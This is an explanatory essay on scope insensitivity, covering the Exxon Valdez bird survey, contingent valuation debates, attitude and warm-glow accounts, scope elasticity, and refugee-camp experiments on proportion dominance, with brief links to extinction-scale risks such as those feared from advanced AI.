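# When Can It Be Rational to Respond Little to the Number of Victims?

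## What happens when the number of victims changes, and what would a defence have to show?

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to respond little or not at all to the quantity of a good or harm, such as the number of lives a programme would save. Someone may value saving 200,000 lives hardly more than saving 2,000. Psychologists and economists have studied the tendency since the 1980s, mostly through surveys about public spending and charity, and psychologists usually class it as an error. Several defences hold that there can be good reasons for a weak response to numbers. The dispute matters for how governments and charities plan for disasters, and most of all for extinction-scale harms, which would kill all or nearly all living people and prevent later generations. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause such a harm.

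### The bird study

The best-known example followed the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska. Exxon expected public authorities to claim damages based on contingent valuation. This survey method puts a money value on public goods by asking people for their willingness to pay, the most money they say they would give for a stated benefit. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine the method. In one experiment, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), they asked visitors to two Atlanta shopping malls about migrating ducks, geese and cranes that die in ponds of waste oil. They described a federal rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, a cost that oil companies would pass on in higher prices. After thinking about their household's income,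 expenses and other uses for the money, respondents stated the most that the household would agree to pay each year.

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one number of birds to answer about. The questionnaires differed only in that number and in its share of the region's 8.5 million migratory waterfowl, given as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent".

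| Birds saved each year | Answers | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer divided by birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The last column shows how little the offers changed while the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Its figures are not prices, since no household would save the birds alone. Exxon stood to gain if the method looked unreliable, though Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, later wrote that the company did not influence the topics or how the work was done. William Desvousges recalled that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

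Individual offers ranged from nothing to more than $1,000, so the means are imprecise. The standard deviations that Desvousges and colleagues report imply a standard error of about $15 on the $8 gap between the mean offers for the smallest and largest programmes. The true gap could be zero or as wide as $37, but even $37 is a little under half of the smaller mean, so the data don't fit anything near a hundredfold rise.

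In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997), a leading defender of contingent valuation, criticised the use of a quick questionnaire that shoppers filled in by themselves and noted that a few very large offers distorted the means. After trimming the extreme answers, Carson found that people offered about $8.50 more for each additional percent of the bird population saved, on a base of about $47. This increase is statistically significant, but it amounts to little more than a third for a hundred times as many birds. Carson accepted that anyone who trusts a mall survey should count the study as evidence of insensitivity.

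Results from other surveys are more mixed. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) collects several that resemble the bird study. British respondents offered only 29 percent more for a road programme that prevented three times as many injuries. In an American survey about chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised offers by a factor of four. However, Carson gathered more than 30 tests that used independent groups, and of 22 studies in the review, only four found no response to quantity and two more gave mixed results. In one survey run by critics of the method, people offered a mean of about $29 to protect a single wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57. The single area made up about a tenth of the total by size.

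So complete flatness is uncommon, but a response can be real and still be far smaller than the change in quantity. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, point out that the standard test shows whether offers rise by a statistically significant amount, but not whether they rise by enough. They found only three studies that made it possible to judge the size of the response. Weak responses therefore need a defence, including the extreme case of no response at all.

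### Four findings under one name

Writers use "scope insensitivity" for at least four results, and a reason that would justify one may have no bearing on another.

- Flat willingness to pay: the money people offer barely changes with the number saved, as with the birds.
- Proportion dominance: people prefer to save a larger share of those at risk over a larger number, so that 4,500 refugees seem a better rescue in a small camp than in a large one.
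- Declining value per life: each further life saved adds less to the response than the life before it.
- Weak response to very large death tolls: concern stalls or even falls as victims become very numerous, as in the muted public reaction to the genocide in Darfur.

Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, model declining sensitivity to the number of victims as *R = X × N^b*, where *R* is the size of the response, *X* is the response to one victim, *N* is the number of victims, and *b* lies between 0 and 1. If *b* is 0.5, a hundred times as many victims draw ten times the response. The mean offers for 2,000 and 200,000 birds correspond to a *b* of about 0.02. The paper models the collapse of concern with a negative *b*, so that the response shrinks with every added victim.

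### Why many researchers call this an error

The argument that it is an error to respond little to the number of victims starts from the premise that every life has the same value. Twice as many lives should then have twice the value, so Dickert and colleagues set *b* at 1, which makes the response a straight line, *R = X × N*. They add that the line describes how much aid to give only where the next life costs as much to save as the last, as with one more vaccine or one more bowl of rice.

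Responding little to the number of victims can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a government used the mean offers in the bird study as its spending limits. It would approve a plan that cost each household $79 and saved 2,000 birds a year, but reject one that cost $89 and saved 200,000. For ten dollars more per household, it could have saved another 198,000 birds. If the plans saved people instead, a government using the same limits would let a great many more die to save each household ten dollars. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, attributes such judgments to a confusion in which people judge how important a kind of good is without considering how much of it is on offer.

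Valuing lives equally produces a straight line only if the value of saving one person stays the same however many others are saved, and if the values of separate lives add up to a total. In 1977, the philosopher John Taurek accepted that lives are equal but denied that their values add up. He held that a rescuer who can save either one person or fifty should flip a coin, which gives everybody the same chance.

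Economists do not require willingness to pay to rise in proportion to the number of victims. According to Carson, economic theory predicts that people will pay more for more of a good they want, but not how much more. Peter Diamond, an economist on the other side of the dispute, proposed a stricter requirement, the adding-up test, which Kahneman and colleagues endorse. Under this test, what a person would pay for two parts together should equal what they would pay for the first part alone plus what they would pay for the second once they have the first, after allowing for the money already spent. Carson replies that the test depends on strong assumptions about people's preferences.

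The adding-up test allows the amount someone would pay to rise very little with the number of victims. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 passes if, once the first 2,000 were safe, they would pay only $8 to save the other 198,000. Such preferences are strange but not contradictory. The bird study does not show whether anyone has them, because the researchers never asked about that additional amount.

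### Separate groups and the same person

Each respondent in the bird study gave one figure for one number of birds, so none contradicted themselves or said that 200,000 birds are worth no more than 2,000. Because the researchers assigned the numbers at random, they could infer that people asked about 2,000 birds would on average have offered much the same if asked about 200,000 instead. The study doesn't show what those people would have offered if they had seen both numbers.

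In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, one group rated how large the number 9 is on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group rated 221. The mean ratings were 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. Birnbaum argued that people compare 9 with other small numbers and 221 with other three-digit ones. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested this explanation in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (2019) and instead attributed the result to the 1-to-10 scale and the wording of the task. On either explanation, comparing the two groups suggests a belief that no participant held, namely that 9 is larger than 221.

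Offers of money are less affected by this problem than ratings, since a dollar is worth the same in every group, but they are not immune to it. Kahneman and colleagues note that a person who hears of 20,000 dead birds, with no other figure for comparison, can hardly judge whether that is many. Boyle makes a related point in his foreword to the reissue of the bird study by Desvousges and colleagues, where he says that shoppers in a market can see the alternatives side by side, while the respondents in the malls could not. Comparing separate groups also requires larger samples to detect a difference of a given size.

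When one person judges several quantities, the number usually makes a difference. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to the design, which draws attention to quantity and gives people a standard for calling a quantity large or small. Even then, people tend not to use the number as if they were multiplying it by the value of each victim. In unpublished research they describe, respondents read about animal species that had declined by various percentages and decided how much of a $40 contribution to divert to each. Respondents gave more when the decline was larger, but the increase was nearly the same for well-loved and unpopular species. If they were multiplying the value of an animal by the number lost, the increase should have been greater for species they cared more about.

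For the question of rationality, answers from people who see both numbers matter more than answers from people who see only one, although a critic could object that showing both hints at the answer the researcher wants. Someone who sees both and offers more for the larger rescue does not believe that numbers are irrelevant, so a defence that attributes that belief to them misdescribes them. The more promising defences explain why people's response may justifiably stay small after they compare the numbers.

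### How good, what one ought to do, and what one will pay

The straight line in the argument from equality describes how good an outcome is, while the bird survey measured what people said they would pay. What a person ought to do is a third question, and all three can have different answers. Most people would agree that the deaths of two strangers are worse than the death of one child, but that a parent may still save their own child first. Similarly, a person might think a programme would do enormous good but offer only $25 towards it, because money is short, the oil companies should pay, or the nets might not work.

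Requiring payment to rise in proportion to the number of birds gives absurd results. If $80 is right for 2,000 birds, a household would owe $8,000 a year for 200,000. Refusing to pay $8,000 is no evidence that a person values the birds wrongly. But a defence of the small offer may have no bearing on how bad 200,000 deaths are. Several defences look stronger than they are because their supporters establish a conclusion about payment or duty and then treat it as a conclusion about value.

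Most real choices also involve chance, and the usual way to handle it is to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If lives count equally and add up, a plan with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, and otherwise no effect, has the same expected value as saving 100 people for certain. This method gives great weight to small changes in the risk of vast disasters. If an event would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting later generations.

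One can dispute that figure by denying that the value *v* keeps growing with the number of lives, or by doubting the proposed probability *p*. One can also accept the calculation but deny that it settles what a particular person must do.

### Three tests for a defence

Each defence is a rational reconstruction, which shows what good reasons, if any, would support a judgment, whether or not people had those reasons in mind. An unflattering psychological explanation of the judgment therefore does not refute the defence. People may offer $80 because they picture a single oil-soaked bird, but there may still be a good reason to offer about $80. A defence has to answer three questions.

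1. Does it predict the pattern that researchers observed?
2. Is the consideration it relies on a good reason for responding weakly to numbers?
3. Does that reason still apply when everyone could die?

One possible defence is that households have limited budgets. If this explained the offers, they would level off near the most a household can spare. The median offer was $25 a year regardless of the number of birds, far below that point for most families, and Kahneman and colleagues reject the explanation because the sums are so small. A limited budget also cannot explain why people offered so much for the smallest programme. At the rate per bird that the 200,000-bird group offered, saving 2,000 birds would be worth 88 cents. A limited budget is still a good reason for a household to offer no more, since nobody has to give money they do not have. It also limits what a household can pay to prevent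 human extinction, but it has no bearing on how bad extinction would be or how a government should rank it against smaller disasters.

Extinction needs separate treatment because it differs so much from the case in the bird survey. At most about 2 percent of the waterfowl were in danger, and the rest would have gone on breeding. Extinction would leave no survivors, and the people deciding how much to spend on preventing it would be among the victims. Dickert and colleagues allow for such a case by following the straight line only until deaths begin to threaten the group's survival. Past that threshold, they set *b* above 1, so that each further life counts for more than the one before. If they are right, a flat response is a larger mistake near extinction than anywhere below the threshold.

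## What does a stated dollar amount measure?

Kahneman and colleagues think that people who hear about a public cause first have a feeling about it, then look for a sum of money that conveys how strong the feeling is. If they are right, a household that offers $80 for a bird programme is expressing the strength of its feeling rather than naming a price, so the shoppers in the bird study did not undervalue the larger programme.

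### From a picture to a dollar figure

In social psychology, an attitude is a tendency to regard something with some degree of favour or disfavour. People have attitudes to dolphins, politicians and abstract ideas, and express them by smiling, voting, donating or shouting. Kahneman and colleagues treat an answer in a contingent valuation survey as another such expression. A respondent reads about birds dying in oil ponds and pictures a typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers. The picture causes a feeling, and the respondent translates the strength of that feeling into dollars. The number of birds plays no part in this process, since the respondent pictures the same dying bird whether 2,000 or 200,000 die. Kahneman and colleagues call this valuation by prototype.

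Kahneman and colleagues find the same habit in other kinds of judgment. In experiments on pain, participants report their discomfort from moment to moment and later judge the whole episode. They judge it mostly by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. An episode's ending strongly affects which moment they treat as typical, so adding milder pain at the end can make the episode seem less bad, even though it contains more pain. Because the habit is so general, Kahneman and colleagues doubt that better questionnaires can remove it.

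Even when people consider quantity, as in the experiment on declining animal species, they seem to add it to their feeling as a separate consideration, much as someone might think that a medical procedure is painful but at least short. Participants' ratings of importance in that experiment showed the same pattern as their contributions, even though the ratings didn't involve money.

### The study of 37 headlines

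Much of the evidence comes from Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*. In the summer of 1991 they recruited 1,441 visitors at a science museum in San Francisco and showed them brief headlines about public problems, 37 in all, such as a threat to a species or a rise in a disease. Each visitor answered one type of question about a selection of the problems:

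- how much they would contribute to a remedy through their tax return
- how strongly they would support government action
- how much personal satisfaction they would get from contributing (for 19 of the problems)
- how important the problem was, with no remedy mentioned.

Kahneman and Ritov ranked the problems by the average answer to each question and compared the rankings. The rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, ran from 0.76 between money and importance to 0.87 between political support and satisfaction. When they repeatedly redrew samples from the answers to a single question, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.90, which is not much higher. So a researcher who wanted to know how the public ranks these problems could have asked almost any of the four questions.

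A person who knew exactly what each remedy was worth to them would also offer more for the problems they considered important, so high correlations do not show that people were expressing feelings instead of stating prices. Other results from the study are harder to explain if the offers were prices. After Kahneman and Ritov counted every offer above $100 as $100, the mean offers ranged from $2.24 for a threat to Spanish moss to $23.96 for the burning of South American rain forest. It is hard to believe that the rain forest is worth only about ten times as much as the moss. Differences between the problems accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in offers, compared with 16 percent of the variation in ratings of importance. Nearly half of the variation in offers arose because some people named larger sums than others regardless of the problem.

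In another part of the study, some visitors read that pollution threatened reptiles on the Mexican coast, while others read the same headline about sea turtles or lizards. Visitors offered more for turtles than for reptiles, although turtles are reptiles. Offers were also larger for a rise in a blood cancer among the young than for a rise in the same cancer in general. Nobody would pay more for part of a good than for all of it, but people may well find a turtle more moving to picture than a reptile.

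Kahneman and Ritov's study used headlines in a museum, which is far from a careful survey, and they claim only that their results shift the burden of proof. Kahneman and colleagues describe a later study that was closer to normal survey practice, in which 190 citizens completed five surveys of realistic length on subjects such as wolves, salmon and oil spills. The rankings by money and by rating scales again agreed closely, with correlations between 0.67 and 1. Damage awards, which involve no purchase, show the same pattern. When 899 people eligible for jury service judged 28 cases of injury by a company's product, the ranking by damages awarded correlated at 0.80 with the ranking by outrage at the company's behaviour.

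If people have a feeling to express but no price in mind, the sum they name should be easy to influence. In one experiment, researchers first asked visitors whether they would pay a particular amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year, then asked for the most they would pay. The mean offer was $20 among visitors first asked about $5 and $143 among those first asked about $400. Raising an arbitrary figure in the question thus increased offers sevenfold, while a hundredfold increase in the number of birds had increased them by a tenth.

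### Paying for moral satisfaction

In *Valuing public goods*, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) argued that respondents pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and that the amount is a poor measure of the economic value of what the cause achieves. Economists use James Andreoni's term "warm glow" for the pleasure of giving itself, apart from anything the gift brings about. Ten dollars makes almost no difference to a famine, but the donor may feel just as good about giving it to relieve hunger in Ethiopia as in the whole of Africa.

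Kahneman and Knetsch's telephone survey is the best-known demonstration of the embedding effect, in which the value people give to a good depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of something larger. People in one group said what they would pay for a broad package of environmental services, then how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and then how much of the disaster preparedness money should go to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third considered only rescue equipment and personnel. Carson's review gives the mean answers.

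| Good | Group 1 (66 people) | Group 2 (78 people) | Group 3 (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People who considered rescue equipment first said they would pay $123 for it, while people who considered it after two larger goods said they would pay $14. The groups gave fairly similar amounts for whichever good they considered first, as we would expect if each group were paying for about the same amount of satisfaction.

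Carson disputes both readings. In economic theory, a good can lose value when it comes later in a sequence, because people have already committed some money and secured partial substitutes. Carson adds that the first group had little reason to think environmental services included disaster preparedness, so the larger good did not clearly contain the smaller one. Carson also argues that motives are irrelevant to economic value. If people would actually pay $100 for rescue equipment, it is worth $100 to them, whether they enjoy the equipment or the giving.

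A weakness of that last argument is that people could get the same satisfaction from giving to many other causes. The satisfaction is a real benefit to the giver, but it doesn't measure what this cause achieves. If a government counted $123 per household as the value of rescue equipment, it would be counting satisfaction that people might have got equally well from giving to a fund for sea turtles.

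Some evidence also counts against moral satisfaction, or "warm glow", as the cause of flat offers. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with warm glow, with people treating the question as a request for a contribution, and with mental budgets for particular kinds of goods. They favoured an explanation based on which features of a good stand out. In one experiment, a tenfold increase in the number of human lives saved had no effect on offers. Valuation by prototype concerns how people form the feeling, not what they enjoy about paying, so it could be right even if the warm-glow explanation is wrong.

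### The adding-up test

To apply Peter Diamond's adding-up test, suppose two lakes are polluted. One group of people would pay $50 to clean the north lake. A second group, told that the north lake will be cleaned and that they have already paid for it, would pay another $30 to clean the south lake. A third group says what it would pay to clean both. If the stated amounts are prices, the third group should say about $80, because cleaning both lakes is the same outcome as cleaning one and then the other. If it says $55, the answers fail the test.

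*Testing the Internal Consistency of Contingent Valuation Surveys* (Diamond, 1993) reached a stricter conclusion about the bird study. That conclusion depends on what would happen without the programme. Suppose both lakes are currently clean, and that having one clean lake is worth $50 to someone and having a second adds $30. If pollution threatens only one lake, saving it is worth $30, since the other will remain clean. If pollution threatens both, saving both is worth $80, so saving twice as many lakes is worth more than twice as much.

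The bird study resembles this case, because the questionnaires varied the number of birds in danger and the programme saved all of them. In Diamond's notation, *U(b)* is the value of having *b* birds in existence, *x* is the present population and *y* is the number in danger. Saving them is worth *U(x) − U(x − y)*. If each additional bird adds less value than the one before, each successive death removes more value, so this amount grows faster than *y*. Offers for 200,000 birds should therefore be at least 100 times the offers for 2,000, which means that diminishing marginal value makes a flat response harder to justify.

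Diamond's result requires people to care only about how many birds exist. As Carson points out, someone with such preferences would be indifferent between preventing deaths from oil and breeding the same number of birds elsewhere. Many people would not be indifferent. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, an earlier study of 16 issues, respondents offered somewhat more to deal with a harm when people had caused it than when nature had. Someone who objects to companies killing birds through carelessness may care a great deal about stopping the practice and less about the number of deaths. The amount they offer would then not have to rise a hundredfold, but this does not explain why another 198,000 deaths through carelessness should add only $8.

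### How economists explain flat answers

Defenders of contingent valuation admit that in some surveys the amount people say they would pay barely changes with the quantity of the good, but they mostly blame the surveys. Respondents may misunderstand what is on offer. For example, if a programme buys a habitat that shelters five endangered species, people asked to pay to protect two of them may reasonably assume that they are paying to protect all five. They would then give the same answer as people asked about all five, because both groups have the same good in mind.

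Small samples can also hide a real difference. Schkade and Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud while they answered. The mean offers were $84, $62 and $122 for the three numbers of birds, and the original analysis found no reliable effect. Carson removed the two largest answers, which changed the means to $54, $62 and $88. These means rise with the number of birds, but people offered only about 64 percent more for a hundred times as many birds.

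Carson's broader evidence is that the amounts people say they would pay are often close to the values implied by their actual spending. A comparison of 616 pairs of estimates found correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between the two. However, the comparison covered goods that people use and have some experience of paying for, such as places for recreation, whereas few people have ever paid for a wild bird's survival.

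*Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation Studies* (Søgaard, Lindholt and Gyrd-Hansen, 2012) reports a survey of 2,004 men invited to a screening for heart and vascular disease. On average the men responded to the size of the benefit, but more than half of them failed the tests as individuals. A group can therefore pass the standard test on average even when most of its members do not respond as the theory requires. Men who received more detailed information offered more money but were less sensitive to quantity, so better information does not always make stated amounts more sensitive to scope.

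Carson explains the embedding results by income and substitution effects, but these do not explain the bird study well. In an income effect, someone who has paid for one thing has less left for the next. In a substitution effect, having one good makes another less necessary. Both can lower the amount people say they would pay for a good that comes late in a sequence, but each group in the bird study considered only one programme. Kahneman and colleagues add that reminding people of substitutes usually changes their answers very little. They also note that polluters would welcome the substitution explanation, since it implies that cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes would satisfy the public's demand for clean lakes.

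Disbelief is a more convincing explanation, and Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) measured it in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, using a web survey about preventing an oil spill in Norway's Lofoten islands. The 1,400 respondents were told that a spill would certainly happen within ten years unless the country took new measures, and they voted yes or no on an annual tax to prevent it. Estimated willingness to pay rose from 1,086 Norwegian kroner a year for the mildest spill, which would foul 5 kilometres of coast, to 1,869 kroner for the worst, which would foul 400 kilometres.

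Respondents doubted that the spill was certain. On average they gave the smallest spill a 54 percent chance of happening and the largest a 27 percent chance. It makes sense to pay less to prevent something that probably will not happen, so their answers reflected both how bad they thought each spill would be and how likely they thought it was. When Lopes and Kipperberg corrected for this, the gap between the estimates widened, to 1,020 kroner for the smallest spill and 2,394 for the largest. Disbelief therefore explains part of the weak response, but the corrected offer for the largest spill is still only 2.3 times the offer for the smallest, for 80 times as much coast.

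Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that Norwegians regard Lofoten as so exceptional that any serious spill would ruin it, and that the size of the spill may matter little. This is a coherent reason to pay nearly the same amount to prevent spills of different sizes, because people want to protect an unspoiled place. The reasoning does not easily apply to the birds, because oil ponds were already killing some of them and nobody described the flocks as pristine.

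### Measuring the response

Scope elasticity shows how strongly offers respond to quantity. It is roughly the percentage by which payment rises when quantity rises by 1 percent. For large changes, one can calculate it from the two payments, *W₁* and *W₂*, and the two quantities, *Q₁* and *Q₂*:

*E = ln(W₂ / W₁) / ln(Q₂ / Q₁)*

An elasticity of 1 means that payment rises in proportion to quantity, and 0 means that payment does not change. This elasticity is the exponent *b* in the model by Dickert and colleagues. For the birds, it is ln(88/80) divided by ln(100), or 0.095 divided by 4.6, which is about 0.02. In the study of chlorinated water, offers rose from $3.78 to $15.23 as the risk grew 600-fold, so the elasticity is 1.39 divided by 6.40, or about 0.22.

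| Survey | Increase in quantity | Increase in mean offer | Elasticity | Effect of doubling the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 | 1% more |
| Norwegian oil spill | 80 times | 1.7 times | 0.12 | 9% more |
| Chlorinated water | 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 | 16% more |
| British road injuries | 3 times | 1.3 times | 0.23 | 17% more |
| Wilderness areas, by size | about 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 | 36% more |

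Lopes and Kipperberg report 0.27 for the oil spill because they use a different formula, which divides each change by the average of the two values. This formula works well for small changes but exaggerates the response to very large ones, because the change in quantity divided by the average quantity can never exceed 2, however much the quantity grows.

Economists disagree on how high the elasticity should be. Some theorists consider any value between 0 and 1 consistent with ordinary preferences, and others have proposed minimums of 0.2 or 0.5. Lopes and Kipperberg consider 0.2 adequate. That may be reasonable for checking a survey, but at an elasticity of 0.2, people would still offer only two and a half times as much to save 200,000 lives as to save 2,000.

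Recent work has not settled the dispute. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, note that researchers have begun to separate the size of a response from its statistical significance, as Desvousges, Mathews and Train had urged. The strongest recent result in favour of the surveys comes from Chung (2025), who showed people a video or a virtual-reality presentation about protecting 20 or 50 percent of the Amazon rainforest. The elasticities were 0.576 for video and 0.588 for virtual reality, which means that people offered roughly 70 percent more for two and a half times as much forest. This result is compatible with the attitude account, because half of the Amazon is plainly a lot, unlike 20,000 birds.

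Other recent studies raise doubts about the amounts themselves. Metcalfe and Sen (2022), in *Sensitivity to scope of water and wastewater service valuations*, examined surveys for 18 British water companies. The surveys used nominally similar methods but produced very different values for the same improvements in service. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) warn that the standard format, a single yes-or-no vote on a stated cost, yields so little information that estimates can be imprecise and unreliable.

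### Can it be rational to express an attitude with money?

So far, the attitude account only describes people's psychology. It becomes a defence of responding little to the number of victims only if expressing an attitude is a good reason to pay and that reason does not get stronger as the number of victims grows.

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, argued that it can be rational to do something because of what it stands for. In standard decision theory, an action's value comes from what it causes or might cause. Nozick held that an action can also have value because of what it symbolises, and called this symbolic utility. Treating people with respect, for example, may symbolise being on the side of everything that deserves respect, and a person can reasonably care about that in addition to the effects. Nozick answered the objection that only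 results matter by asking, "But why is this bottom line better than all other lines?"

In *Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility* (2008), the philosopher Wesley Cooper argues that symbolic utility is not just ordinary expected utility under another name. Whether or not he is right, most people accept some form of acting for symbolic reasons, such as putting flowers on graves or voting in elections that one vote will not decide.

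Nozick described two ways in which the symbolic connection might work, and only the second supports a flat response to numbers. In the first, the action takes on the value of whatever it symbolises, so a donation that symbolised the rescue of 200,000 birds should be worth far more to the donor than one that symbolised the rescue of 2,000. In the second, the action allows a person to express an attitude, and they value expressing it. A donation to either programme could express the same concern for wildlife, and the size of a suitable donation would depend on what counts as a sincere gesture for someone of the donor's means.

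Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) gives expression a larger role. On Anderson's account, valuing something means having fitting attitudes towards it, such as love, respect or awe, and an action is rational when it adequately expresses those attitudes. Anderson rejects cost-benefit analysis of environmental protection because different goods call for different attitudes, and putting a dollar figure on all of them misrepresents how people value them. If Anderson is right, a respondent who names $80 for the birds has answered reasonably, but the question was badly chosen because it asked for a dollar figure.

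Nozick and Anderson both need a standard for deciding which attitudes deserve expression. Nozick conceded that symbolic meanings can be bad, citing people who died in duels to maintain their honour. Anderson relies on a social account of rationality, in which people justify their attitudes to one another. According to a 1995 review of *Value in Ethics and Economics* in the journal *Hypatia*, this account cannot rule out racism as neatly as Anderson sometimes implies. A similar worry applies to numbers of victims, since the members of a community could all believe that distant deaths hardly matter and see nothing to correct.

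Expressive reasons also depend on the numbers once people can compare them. Suppose a city holds the same minute's silence after a crash that killed two people and after a flood that killed 20,000. The families of the flood victims could fairly complain that the gesture failed to acknowledge what had happened. Similarly, someone who sees both bird programmes and offers the same amount for each seems to express indifference to the additional 198,000 birds, whatever they intended. The defence is therefore strongest for people who hear of only one number, as the shoppers did, and much weaker for anyone who knows both, as a government choosing between programmes always does.

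### What the answers can tell a government

The attitude defence clears respondents of inconsistency, since groups who offer $80 and $88 have expressed similar concern about similar pictures. But if the amounts express concern, nobody can use them to work out how many times more valuable it is to save 200,000 birds than 2,000. They can show that people care about something, and averages over many people can show what they care about more.

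Kahneman and colleagues similarly suggest that officials first agree on dollar values for a small set of imagined cases of environmental damage, then ask the public to compare each new case with these. Public attitudes would help set the dollar values, while experts would account for what the public tends to neglect, including the extent and duration of the damage.

Surveys about human extinction caused by AI would face the same difficulty. Suppose researchers ask one group what it would pay each year to prevent an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and another group what it would pay to prevent one that kills everyone. If the mean offers are $80 and $90, researchers could not conclude that the public considers extinction only an eighth worse, because both groups may have pictured the same frightening scene. Very large offers would not show that the public places an enormous value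 on future generations either, since a suggested figure in the question could have produced them. The Norwegian results suggest that, if people find extinction less believable than a smaller disaster, a low offer may reflect a low estimate of its probability *p* rather than its value *v*.

Questions about extinction may not get better answers even though respondents' own lives would be at stake. Kahneman and Ritov thought that their account applied best to goods people never expect to use, a category that excludes survival. But the response was also weak in the water survey, which concerned a risk people run by drinking tap water, and most of the men in the study by Søgaard and colleagues failed the tests when considering their own risk of disease.

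Attitude expression therefore gives no reason to think that extinction is only slightly worse than a smaller disaster, or that governments should spend only slightly more to prevent it. It may justify an individual's modest donation to show concern, but a measure that does not work can still satisfy a symbolic reason to act. Nozick observed that people often keep symbolic measures despite strong evidence that they fail, and that a reformer may have to offer a replacement with the same meaning. A government could create an AI safety office with no power to stop anything, and many voters might feel that it had expressed their concern, even though the risk of extinction had not changed.

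## Is the share of victims saved a good guide to how well a programme works?

People may be satisfied with a measure that expresses concern but saves nobody, yet most donors and officials also want to fund programmes that work. The share of victims saved looks like evidence that a programme works. A clinic that saves 80 percent of its patients seems better run than one that saves 2 percent, even if the second saves more lives because it has far more patients. Proportion dominance, or preferring the larger share to the larger number, could therefore be a sensible response to evidence about quality.

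This defence does not explain the bird study. In that study, the share of the birds saved rose along with the number, so people who judged the programmes by share should have offered much more for the largest one. The defence applies to disasters so large that even a big rescue saves only a small share of the victims.

### The refugee camps

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, based two experiments on the refugee crisis of 1994, when more than a million people fled from Rwanda to Zaire. In the first, 54 students imagined that they were officials of a small developing country choosing between programmes of similar cost. Two of the programmes would each supply clean water to save 4,500 refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a plan to repair roads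 and a plan to create jobs at home, but didn't compare the two camps directly. Positive ratings favoured the refugees, up to a maximum of 6. Ratings averaged 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one.

At the end, the researchers asked directly whether it was better to save lives in the smaller or the larger camp. About 44 percent of the students chose the smaller camp, 42 percent had no preference and 14 percent chose the larger, although nearly all the students had just confirmed that both programmes would save the same number of people.

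In the second experiment, 162 students judged whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to a camp. The plane could keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day, whatever the camp's size. It would meet another 45 percent of the need for clean water in a camp of 11,000, but only another 2 percent in a camp of 250,000. The researchers also varied how much of the need other countries were already meeting, and whether the plane's equipment was certain to work or had a 60 percent chance of working. Each student judged all eight combinations.

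| What varied | Expected lives saved each day | Mean benefit rating, from 0 to 8 | Would send the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or large camp | 1,500 or 1,500, if the equipment works | 6.46 or 4.54 | 93% or 59% |
| Much or little earlier aid | 1,500 or 1,500, if the equipment works | 5.73 or 5.27 | 77% or 75% |
| Certain or 60% reliable equipment | 1,500 or 900 | 5.67 or 5.33 | 78% or 74% |

The share of students who would send the plane changed by 34 percentage points with the size of the camp, even though the number of lives saved was the same. It changed by only four points when there was a 40 percent chance that the equipment would fail and save nobody.

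These figures leave out the 17 percent of students who believed that the plane would save substantially more lives in the small camp. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues excluded them because that belief gave them an ordinary reason to prefer the small camp. They kept the 23 percent who believed that the plane would save more lives in the large camp. If those students had followed their beliefs, they would have narrowed the gap between the camps.

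### How many lives justify ten million dollars?

A third experiment asked 165 students to imagine running a charitable foundation. Three medical institutions each wanted $10 million for a new treatment, and the diseases they treated had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people the previous year. For each disease, the students stated the smallest number of lives the treatment would have to save to deserve the money.

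About 65 percent of the students required more lives to be saved when the disease was more common. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives for the rarest disease, 60,000 for the next and 100,000 for the most common. At these thresholds, the foundation would pay up to about $1,100 to save a life from the rarest disease but no more than $100 to save one from the most common. Another 28 percent named the same number for all three diseases. Their median was 100 lives, so they were willing to pay up to $100,000 per life, far more than the first group.

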